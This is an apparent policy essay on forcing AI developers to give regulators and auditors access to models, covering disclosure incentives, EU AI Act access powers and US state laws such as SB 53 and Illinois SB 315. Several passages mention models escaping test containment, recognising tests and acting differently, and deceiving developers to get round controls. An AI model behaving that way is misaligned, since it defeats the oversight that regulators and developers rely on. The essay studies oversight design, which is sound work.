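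Staying silent is safer for a developer when others have a legitimate reason not to disclose. Suppose that disclosure is free for most developers, but that one in five, whatever its score, cannot disclose, perhaps because its contracts with customers forbid it. If outsiders can't tell which ones these are, every other developer that scores below about 31 can stay silent and pass for one of them. This is why claims about security and confidentiality matter so much in negotiations over access. Some are true, which makes the others more believable. A regulator that offers a secure way to examine sensitive records makes such claims harder to use as an excuse.

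In the same model, all companies can still disclose despite the cost if very bad outcomes are common enough, because outsiders would then rate a silent company so low that even a poor one would rather speak. Bertomeu and colleagues also fitted their model to managers' forecasts of company earnings. They estimated that disclosure costs were high on average and varied a lot between companies, so the assumption that disclosure is free seems to fail even in a mature market with professional investors.

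All of this assumes that the audience reasons correctly, and the evidence suggests that many people do not. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which senders chose whether to disclose private information to receivers. The senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were too trusting of senders who withheld information, at least when the receivers did not get repeated feedback on their mistakes.

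Film studios sometimes release a film without first showing it to critics, which provides a test outside the laboratory. These films tend to be below average in quality, according to Camerer and Lovallo. Yet *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) found that withholding a film from critics was associated with 10% to 30% more revenue at American box offices, in a set of 1,303 widely released films. Viewers also tended to be disappointed, which fits the idea that some had failed to see the missing reviews as a warning. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation may partly reflect the type of film that studios choose to withhold.

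There is less evidence about AI products. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) simulated a market where participants could delegate tasks, such as spotting deceptive hotel reviews, to one of ten AI systems. Without information about quality, participants used AI too little when few of the systems were bad and too much when many were, and they learned only a little over ten rounds. Showing them an accuracy score helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, even though the score left out another aspect of quality. The researchers decided what participants saw, so the experiment doesn't show how people react when a company chooses to withhold information. It does suggest that buyers can benefit from an examiner's findings even when they are incomplete.

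Customers may also have little reason to care whether a developer grants access. The buyer in Grossman's example eats the apples, but a business that uses a language model to answer emails bears almost none of the risk that someone else will use the same model to build a weapon. When a hiring tool wrongly rejects an applicant, the harm falls mainly on the applicant, not on the employer that bought the tool. And when disasters are rare, buyers cannot learn from repeated experience to be suspicious. Market pressure is therefore likely to be weakest for harms to third parties, which are a large part of the reason for regulating AI.

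Grossman suggested that sellers can use guarantees to prove quality that examiners cannot check. A carmaker that can't easily describe how well it builds its cars can guarantee them against breakdown, and customers will suspect the quality of cars sold with less than a full guarantee. A developer could similarly promise to compensate customers for specified failures without giving anyone access to its files. The promise would be worth little if a catastrophe bankrupted the company.

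### Arguments for compulsion

Competition can stop developers from volunteering even when all of them would like outside scrutiny. Suppose a month of testing costs a developer $30 million, and a developer that delays its release alone also loses $100 million in sales to a rival. Volunteering then costs $130 million. If the law makes both companies wait, most of the $100 million loss disappears. So an access mandate can reduce C as well as increase pF, which a reward offered to one company can't do. The effect depends on how many rivals the law covers, because a foreign competitor, or one just below the legal threshold, would still gain from the delay.

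Equal terms would also help examiners, who are in a weak position when they need a developer's permission. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, says that the companies have "all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require third-party evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be. The article says that no such laws exist, but it overlooks the audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

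Recent experience supports Kokotajlo's description. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine a model called Astra before its public release. It got four and narrowed its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says that evaluators often need at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Legal minimums for access time and notice would spare evaluators from bargaining over them each time.

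Depending on developers may also affect what examiners report. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. It says it takes no other payment from them and controls its own methods. In the model, a developer that chooses its examiner can reduce C by picking a lenient one or agreeing to a narrow set of questions. The number of voluntary agreements could therefore grow without the public learning much more. A mandate would fix this only if it reduced the developer's control over who the examiner is and what they can ask.

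Other supporters of compulsory access want findings to have consequences. In May 2026 the White House was considering a plan to review new models that might not give it the power to block their release. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, replied that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that safety should not depend on who happens to run a company. She also pointed out that developers often deny full access to evaluators they have no relationship with.

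A developer has far more reason to keep an examiner out if a bad finding can stop a $1 billion product launch than if it leads only to an unflattering report. Laws that give findings real consequences therefore need heavier penalties for refusing access. The same incentive may also explain why developers sometimes welcome examiners who have no power over their decisions.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, supports placing the burden of proof on companies, as officials in California recommended in 2026. A developer would have to show the examiner that it was complying with the safety rules. The law would require the examiner to be as sceptical as Grossman's buyer and count a missing document against the developer. This would address the problem of the single hidden report better than a larger fine, but only for records that the examiner knows should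 exist. However, a company may be unable to prove that a model is safe when nobody knows how to test for the danger.

### Arguments for incentives

The lack of reliable tests is also one of the main reasons to hesitate before making examinations compulsory. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that researchers do not yet know how to evaluate even the simplest systems well, and that results become noisier when they study many interacting agents instead of one model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, said test results are often a poor guide to how models behave in other settings. Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. A law that required a verdict on every model could give the public false confidence.

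None of these researchers was arguing against mandates, and some of what they said supports them. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat at tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Conrad Stosz, who heads governance at the research nonprofit Transluce, considers evaluations some of the best available evidence on whether a model is safe. More importantly, the objection applies mainly to laws that make a release depend on a test score. An examiner can read an incident report or compare a company's policy with its conduct without first working out how to test a model. Deeper access would also help researchers develop better tests.

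A shortage of qualified people is harder to overcome. Even Wiblin accepts that there are not yet enough independent evaluators to audit every frontier company in depth, and Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. If a law required more audits than good examiners could do, developers would have to wait or hire bad ones. An incentive scheme can expand as examiners become available. Supporters of a mandate can reply that examiners will stay scarce until someone guarantees them work. Starting with a few of the largest developers would provide some of that work without requiring hundreds of audits at once.

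Laws can also go out of date. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes a dilemma in which early rules may entrench ineffective policies and late ones may leave society exposed to serious risks. The report favours the approach of SB 53, under which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them while public bodies verify the claims. This gives companies room to change their methods. The question of access remains, however, because officials who can see only what a company chooses to disclose have little way to verify its claims.

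A law can reduce the problem by setting a general duty and leaving an agency to update the list of materials. A list fixed in statute might require output probabilities but omit the logs of agents that nobody had built when the legislature voted. A general duty avoids this but leads to more disputes over what it covers. Incentives are easier to revise, since the government can change a contract's terms when it comes up for renewal. They can also start sooner. Wiblin notes that a law California passes in 2027 would by default take effect only in January 2028.

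Critics of mandates also worry about box-ticking, in which a developer satisfies the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. A company could provide thousands of irrelevant documents, send an engineer who knows little to the interviews, or give 20 days of access to a model that it is about to replace. The risk is plausible, but compulsory audits of frontier developers are too new to show how common it would be. Rewards can also encourage box-ticking. If a certificate brings legal protection or government contracts, companies will look for the least demanding examination that earns one.

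Dean Ball, a policy analyst now at OpenAI, has proposed a system of private governance based on incentives. Supporters of this approach hope to make cooperation more attractive than refusal, so that companies have a reason to make the process work. This helps when the examiner needs engineers to explain an unfamiliar system, because that kind of help is hard to compel. But it works only if the incentive is worth something to the company. In September 2026 six companies signed an accord at the White House that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Breaking the pledge carries no legal penalty, so pF is close to zero, and each company's decision depends on its reputation and on whatever else it hopes to gain.

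The other common objections to compulsion concern innovation and cost. On innovation, Hatheway cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 54% of respondents were wary of AI, and argues that independent evaluation would build the trust that wider adoption depends on. The survey does not show that audits would reassure people, and an audit that uncovered serious problems might make them warier, at least at first. To cover the cost of research and computing, she suggests a mixture of public and philanthropic money, some of it redirected from existing technology subsidies. This would also make examiners less dependent on the companies they examine. But it would not cover the developer's own staff time and delays, which are part of C however the examiner is funded.

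## Access powers in the EU AI Act

The EU relies mainly on compulsion. Under the AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, the European Commission can order developers of general-purpose models to give it access and fine those that refuse. National regulators have separate, narrower powers over high-risk systems such as hiring and credit tools.

The Commission has begun to use its powers, but most rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

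| Rules | Apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Developers' duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

### From a warning to an access order

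If a new model seems able to escape the isolated environments in which its developer tests it, a warning may come from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission. The panel has had 60 members since 1 June 2026, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). It can issue a "qualified alert" when a model presents a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. A third of the members, or 20 people, can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The panel itself cannot compel anyone. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, assesses whether to send the demand, according to SpringLex's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance*.

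Warnings can also come from inside the industry. In the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the AI Office announced a secure reporting tool for people who work with AI developers and a channel for businesses that build products on other companies' models. Such reports could help regulators find a single hidden document, such as an incident report, because an employee may know it exists when a regulator does not.

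The AI Office may start with a "structured dialogue", in which it asks the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The dialogue is optional, and the developer faces no specific fine for being unhelpful in it.

Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can formally demand the documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. If a model escaped its test environment, that might include test transcripts, incident reports and the environment's design. The Commission's request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

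The AI Office can also examine the model itself. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, it must consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, before any evaluation. It may evaluate any general-purpose model to check the developer's compliance if the information it obtained under Article 91 was insufficient. It may also investigate EU-wide risks from a model in the "systemic risk" category, without first asking for documents. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists insufficient information and an alert from the scientific panel as the triggers for an evaluation, but Article 92 is a little broader because it mentions the alert only as a particular example. In an emergency, the AI Office could therefore start an evaluation without waiting for documents or an alert.

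### What the Commission can ask for

Article 92 allows access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, makes this broad wording much more specific. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It may also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. These formal powers go well beyond what outside evaluators have usually obtained by agreement.

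Each access decision must specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline, and may also set minimum speeds. A decision about the model in the example might require 30 working days of access to a version without refusal training, the ability to record its activations on the developer's servers, and enough capacity for 100,000 queries a day. The developer must not impose technical or other limits that materially impede the evaluation, so sharply slowing the API after the first thousand queries would break the rules.

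The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging of an evaluation, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A developer that could read the questions might train the model to pass the test, or recognise the examiner's account and serve it a safer version of the model. But logs can also be used to check whether an examiner has misused the model or copied something without permission, so the Commission needs its own reliable record if the developer's logs are off.

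The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It may pick members of the scientific panel directly, select people from a standing list or hire them through ordinary public procurement. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract counts against an expert's independence but does not automatically disqualify them. This could limit the Commission's choice of experts, because many of the people with the most experience of testing frontier models gained it through agreements with the companies that build them.

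A developer can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert fails the criteria. Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security procedures. Article 78 of the Act, which protects trade secrets and source code, limits authorities to the data they strictly need. It also requires them to secure this data and delete it when they no longer need it.

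### What refusal can cost

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to give access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum fine applies to withholding information, giving misleading answers and breaking the Act's other rules for general-purpose models.

The single ceiling on fines could encourage a developer to refuse access if it knows that access would reveal an infringement serious enough for the maximum fine. Refusal risks a fine with the same maximum but keeps the evidence private, so it could be cheaper unless the Commission fined the developer repeatedly or restricted its model. Article 101 does not state whether the Commission can impose one maximum fine for the refusal and another for the underlying infringement.

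In urgent cases the Commission can go further and order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the EU market, even before it opens formal proceedings. It needs preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A refusal to give access might count as evidence of an infringement, but the Commission would still have to show the urgent risk, perhaps without having had access to the model.

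Fines take longer. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus evidence. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission generally has five years from the infringement to impose a fine, but each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court. A developer therefore can't just wait out the deadline, but a fine imposed years later does little to help an examiner who needs access before a release.

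Daily penalties would put more pressure on a developer that stalls. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" in its rules for setting the amount, but does not expressly give a power to impose them. The European Parliament and Council created that power in the omnibus, but only for AI systems that the AI Office supervises. An AI system is a finished product, such as a chatbot, rather than the model inside it. The Office has exclusive responsibility for many systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. It also supervises systems that are part of the very large platforms and search engines covered by the Digital Services Act.

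For these systems, the Office can impose payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day that a company resists an investigation or inspection. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day. After 219 days at that rate, the payments would equal a fine of 3% of annual turnover.

The Office's other powers over these systems also go further than Article 92. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms and question staff, with police help if necessary and a judge's permission where national law requires it. They can also order a company to explain its system and preserve data. Article 92 gives no express right to interview anyone. The Office might therefore learn more by investigating a developer's chatbot than by evaluating the model behind it, if it has grounds to investigate the chatbot. But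 the Office can enter premises only within the EU, and most leading frontier developers have their main offices and research staff in the United States.

### The separate route for high-risk systems

When a bank uses AI to score loan applicants, the national regulator that already supervises the bank normally examines the system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of *Article 74*. Other national bodies cover other uses, and the Act calls them all market surveillance authorities.

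These authorities are entitled to full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the datasets used to train, validate and test it, where this is relevant and necessary for their work. Where appropriate, and subject to security safeguards, they can get access through an API or another remote tool.

Source code is harder to get. The authority must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions. It must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and it must have already tried testing or auditing based on the developer's data and documentation, or have found that these are not enough.

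If the authority suspected that a credit tool marks down applicants from certain neighbourhoods, it would first read the documentation and check whether those neighbourhoods were underrepresented in the training data. It might then submit pairs of applications that differ only in their postcodes. It would have a good case for reading the code only if this test did not settle the matter, for example because the scores differed and the developer's documents could not explain why.

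The exhaustion test is reasonable for many fairness questions, since Goyal and colleagues found that more queries usually improved bias estimates more than deeper access did. But if a developer manipulated the answers, the authority might not realise that ordinary testing had failed, and so might never have grounds to ask for the code.

Two gaps in Article 74 matter more than the tests. First, it mentions source code but not weights. In a machine-learning system, the source code may describe how the system trains and runs, but the weights determine most of its behaviour. Second, it covers only the datasets used in development, which won't show whether the applicants a bank accepted later repaid their loans. To calculate error rates, the authority would have to get those records from the bank under its more general powers to demand information.

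Notified bodies, the accredited organisations that assess some products before sale, have different access rights under Annex VII of the Act. They get access to the training, validation and testing datasets where they need it, and may ask the developer for more evidence or further tests. If the developer's tests are unsatisfactory, the notified bodies must carry out suitable tests themselves. They can also examine the trained model and its parameters, but only on a reasoned request, where this is necessary and after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

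| Examiner | Deepest access named | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Commission, for general-purpose models (Article 92) | Weights, source code, hosting infrastructure and anything employees can use | Appropriate to the aims of the evaluation |
| National authorities, for high-risk systems (Article 74) | Source code | Necessary, and other checks exhausted or insufficient |
| Notified bodies, before sale (Annex VII) | Trained model and its parameters | Necessary, and other reasonable means exhausted and insufficient |

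Annex VII lists the more useful item but applies to fewer systems. Among systems that are high-risk because of their use, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, can currently require assessment by a notified body. The annex's access rules also cover high-risk AI in some regulated products, including medical devices that need outside assessment. Developers of hiring and credit tools assess their own compliance, so the first outsider with a legal right to inspect a hiring tool's internals may be a national authority acting after the tool is on sale.

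Bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain documents about such a tool. Under the omnibus, their requests under the AI Act go to the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the developer if necessary. The equality bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to ask the developer directly.

Authorities can make little use of Article 74 because the high-risk rules have been delayed. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but the requirements that an authority would check a hiring tool against do not apply until December 2027. Even then, a tool already on the market will remain exempt, however long employers use it, unless its developer significantly changes the design. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

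### What the Code of Practice adds

The Commission's powers are for official investigations, while the EU relies on the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for routine testing by outsiders. According to Charnock and colleagues, signatories commit to giving external evaluators adequate resources and "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

The code allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues believe these standards correspond to their levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. A developer that offered AL1 and one that offered AL3 could therefore both claim to have given appropriate access, although an evaluator with AL3 would be much more likely to find a hidden ability.

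"Best practice" also depends partly on what developers already do. If all developers give evaluators little access, the benchmark stays low, and one that offers slightly more can present itself as a leader. Charnock and colleagues expect the standards to change over time. They also discuss AEF-1, the voluntary standard for outside evaluations, under which evaluators should have "sufficient technical access" to assess the characteristics in question. That wording is an improvement because it ties access to the purpose of the test, but the evaluator and the developer must still negotiate the details.

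Signing the code brings only a modest legal benefit. It helps a developer show that it complies with the Act but, according to the omnibus's preamble, does not create a presumption of conformity, which would have required regulators to prove that a signatory was breaking the rules. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A signatory that kept its commitments could hope for a smaller fine, though Article 101 does not guarantee a reduction, and breaking them might count against the company.

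Signatories could also expect closer contact with the regulator. EUbusiness reported that in the first year the AI Office would work closely with developers, especially those that adhered to the code, to help them comply. The European Commission later reported that most of the relevant developers had signed the code, and that the Office had received information and held technical discussions with developers that year. The code may therefore have given the Office a better idea of what to ask for when its powers began.

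### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission used its new powers within weeks. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

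Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026) says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reportedly received requests about internal security. The AI Office reportedly asked how the companies tested models for cybersecurity risks, what stopped models from taking unauthorised actions, and how staff responded when a model escaped containment. These questions all concern internal tooling and procedures. The requests are binding because a developer can be fined for ignoring an Article 91 request or giving a misleading reply.

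Borak described the requests as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act, which implies that the Commission had not begun an Article 92 evaluation by 26 August. It is harder to establish whether it has begun one since, because neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires it to announce an evaluation. The August requests could lead to an evaluation, because the Commission will have met the main condition for examining a company's model if the company's answers do not give enough information to show whether it complies.

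### Where the powers may fall short

An access order could fail because the parties disagree about its scope. The implementing regulation allows almost any kind of access that is "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so a developer that wants to resist will probably argue about the objectives. For example, it could easily challenge a request for all the weights to investigate one faulty safety filter. The Commission can reduce this risk by explaining in each decision why a cheaper or less intrusive method would not work.

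It is also unclear how far Article 92 extends beyond the finished model. The article refers to the general-purpose model "concerned", but does not specify whether this includes earlier versions that only the developer's staff have used. Evaluators such as Apollo Research are especially worried about those versions. Logs of how employees use a model, and records of the compute used for other models, fit more naturally under Article 91, which leaves the developer to find the records and hand them over.

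The AI Office needs specialist staff to use these powers well. The omnibus requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources, but makes this subject to the ordinary budget process, so it guarantees no particular sum. The omnibus has also increased the Office's workload by having it supervise many AI products as well as the models behind them. The European Commission has invited bids for outside technical help with AI safety, including a contract for evaluating AI agents. Contractors would add expertise quickly, but the Office still needs permanent staff who can judge the quality of their tests.

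Compute is the clearest omission, as neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation expressly requires a developer to supply it free of charge or states who pays for it. TNW reports that the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI, the company under investigation, provided for free. The investigators spent them on their main analytical tool, an OpenAI model that read more than 70,000 messages exchanged by about 1,200 agents.

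The Commission could try to fill the gap with its existing powers. An order specifying a minimum number of queries per second in effect requires the developer to run enough hardware to answer them. The Commission could also argue that a large bill is a constraint that materially impedes the evaluation. A developer could reply that a duty to provide access does not require free access, and neither text settles the point.

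The omnibus is more explicit about AI products under the Office's supervision, allowing the Office to recover the full cost of its enforcement work, including technical resources, from a company that has broken the rules. A similar clause for general-purpose models would help, but the Commission would still need the money in advance and would bear the cost itself whenever a model complied.

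## Audit and access mandates in US law and bills

Congress has not given any regulator the power to order access to a frontier model, as the European Commission can. California and New York require developers to publish and report information about their own safety work, and Illinois will also require an annual outside audit from 2028. No proposal to give outsiders access to the models themselves has become law.

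| Measure | Who gets access | To what | When | Cost of refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Nobody | Developers send the state summaries and incident reports | Since January 2026 | No access duty to breach; up to $1 million per violation of the other duties |
| Illinois, SB 315 (enacted) | An auditor hired by the developer | "All materials reasonably necessary" for the audit | Every year from 2028 | Action by the state attorney general |
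| New York, RAISE Act (enacted) | Nobody | Developers publish and report information | No access date | No access duty to breach |
| California's November 2026 recommendations (not binding) | Auditors licensed by the state | Models, to a "sufficient" degree | Throughout training, development and deployment | For the legislature to decide |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (not law) | US Department of Energy | Code, training data, weights and design details | On request, before deployment | At least $1 million a day and a ban on deployment |
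| White House vetting idea, May 2026 (not law) | Federal agencies | New models | Before release | No penalty reported |

### California's SB 53

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that preceded SB 53, and asked a group of experts for a new policy framework. Their final report, in June 2025, concluded that the industry needed independent outside evaluation, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Legislators wrote SB 53 to carry out the experts' recommendations, but removed its audit requirement before passing it.

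Legislators dropped the audit duty from SB 53 as one of several concessions to the bill's opponents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that an earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, applied to large developers with revenue above $100 million and allowed fines of up to $10 million. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, cut the maximum fine to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. Anthropic supported the bill, while the trade groups Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed it.

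The remaining duties are mostly to document and report. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model. About every three months, it must also send the California Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

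The developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and its report on each model must state how far third parties were involved. A developer could comply with both duties by writing that it seldom uses third parties and reporting that none took part. A developer whose framework promises outside testing must carry it out, because developers must follow their own frameworks. But it can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

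OES depends heavily on what developers choose to write. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must keep the unredacted text for five years. The committee's summary of the bill lists no power for OES to demand that text or inspect a model. The tools for the public verification that Ziosi and colleagues describe are therefore indirect. An employee may report a false claim, or the attorney general may sue over one. The ban on false statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith.

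The maximum fine is also small. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) says the state can seek up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to publish a required document or report an incident, or makes a materially false statement about compliance. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of revenue, though several violations would cost more.

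SB 53 has another weakness. Its main reporting duty may not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, one of the most serious AI incidents of 2026. The law defines four types of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and the break-in apparently injured nobody. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage. The break-in would have counted most easily under the fourth type, in which a model deceives its developer to get round its controls. Even then, the deception would have had to show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and it would not have counted if it happened in a test designed to provoke it.

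California is now pursuing that incident in court. *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026) reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was suing OpenAI for allegedly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. US civil procedure usually lets each side demand relevant documents from the other, so the lawsuit could give the state logs and emails that SB 53 does not. But a lawsuit is a slow substitute for an access mandate, and it starts only after something has gone wrong.

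### Illinois SB 315

Illinois copied much of SB 53, including its compute and revenue thresholds, and added the audit requirement that California had dropped. The law firm Cooley says this requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer. Illinois also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they have good reason to believe one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California.

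The auditor must decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, assess the developer's internal controls and governance, identify material departures from the law and recommend improvements where appropriate. For example, a developer's framework might bar staff from using a new model widely until it has passed a test for autonomous hacking. The auditor could compare the test date with the access records. If the test took place on 20 March and 3,000 employees had been using the model since 1 March, the developer would have broken its framework, which the law requires it to follow.

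It is less clear whether the auditor must also assess the quality of the hacking test. Cooley expects auditors to evaluate judgments about model safety and verify that safeguards work. The four tasks can also be read more narrowly, as requiring the auditor to check only that the developer did what it said it would do. Such an audit could find some of the gaps between policy and practice that Brundage and colleagues expect at AAL-2. But auditors at that level also repeat some of the developer's tests, an important step that this audit would omit.

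The developer must provide only the materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, so the choice between these readings determines what the auditor can see. On the narrower reading, these materials are policies, test results, access logs and records of decisions. On the broader one, the auditor has a good argument for being allowed to query the model, use the developer's test harness and perhaps examine a version without refusal training. A developer could reply that "materials" means documents and records, not live access to a model. Illinois could avoid the dispute by issuing guidance before 2028 that lists what an auditor should normally get.

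The developer's right to keep auditors on its premises and limit their notes and copying may cause as much trouble. These limits reduce the risk of leaks, but they make it hard to compare thousands of log entries or show a second expert why a result looks wrong. An auditor could ask to run its analysis on the developer's computers and leave the data there, which would protect the secrets without forcing auditors to rely on memory.

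Cooley suggests that before their first audit, developers review the role of legal privilege, which protects certain communications with lawyers. This hints at another dispute, because a developer that asked its lawyers to direct an incident investigation might try to withhold the findings from its auditor. The firm also warns that audit reports could guide regulators and become evidence in lawsuits. This increases C, the cost of granting access in the earlier formula, and gives developers a reason to keep the audit narrow.

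The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who must have suitable expertise, avoid specified conflicts of interest and follow accepted auditing standards. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version. It must also give the report to the attorney general and to the state agency responsible for emergency management and homeland security. The state has no automatic right to the evidence behind the auditor's conclusions.

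The attorney general enforces the law. A developer that hired no auditor would be easy to catch, because no report would arrive. Withholding a single document would be much harder to punish, since the state would also have to show that the auditor reasonably needed it. Auditors could help by listing in each report what they asked for and did not get. The state's separate filing rule adds little pressure to cooperate, since a developer could file its disclosure statement, pay the fee and still obstruct its auditor.

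### New York and narrower audit laws

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not compel access or require an independent audit. According to Cooley, it requires frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports much like California's and, like Illinois, makes large developers file registration-style disclosures and pay towards the cost of regulation.

California does require audits for one kind of AI product. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that in September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, programs designed to act as a friend or confidant. The law covers chatbots based on how people use them, so it can apply to a small company with a cheap model.

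These laws do little to open hiring and credit tools to examination. Newsom also signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. The act limits how employers may use the software but does not help examiners test it for bias. An employer could keep a human in the process and still use a tool that treats one group unfairly.

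### California's plan for compulsory audits

Newsom returned to audits after the incidents of summer 2026, signing the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. The order brought forward deadlines for carrying out SB 813 and AB 1405, two new laws that regulate AI auditors, but imposed no duties on developers. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the laws do not require anyone to have an audit. One of them provides for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the state designates to assess AI systems.

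The order also gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, with advice from national experts. The agency had to consider whether large frontier developers should embed IVOs in their laboratories for periodic audits, and whether outsiders should verify the safety documents that developers already file. It also had to consider a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would check regularly, and widening the definition of critical safety incidents to cover the recent ones.

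Newsom presented the resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in Washington on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the report calls for the state to set baseline standards and for companies to undergo independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Such testing would cover the period of internal use before release. A law could achieve this by having auditors on site permanently or through repeated visits.

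UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu Agency, describes audits in which licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures, continually assess the models and send the state their unredacted findings. The developer would have to give the IVOs sufficient access to its models.

The word "sufficient" is about as open to dispute as the phrases in Illinois law and the EU code, but an IVO would have a stronger bargaining position than an ordinary auditor because it would have a published standard to test against and could lose its licence. If the standard required that a model not help a novice culture a dangerous pathogen, the IVO would have strong grounds to ask for a helpful-only version. Legislators could strengthen its position further by letting the state, instead of the developer, settle disputes over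 access.

OpenAI could redact the outside report on the Hugging Face break-in. The Californian proposal would avoid this weakness by giving officials the unredacted findings. The public might still see an edited version, but officials could judge whether the edits were fair.

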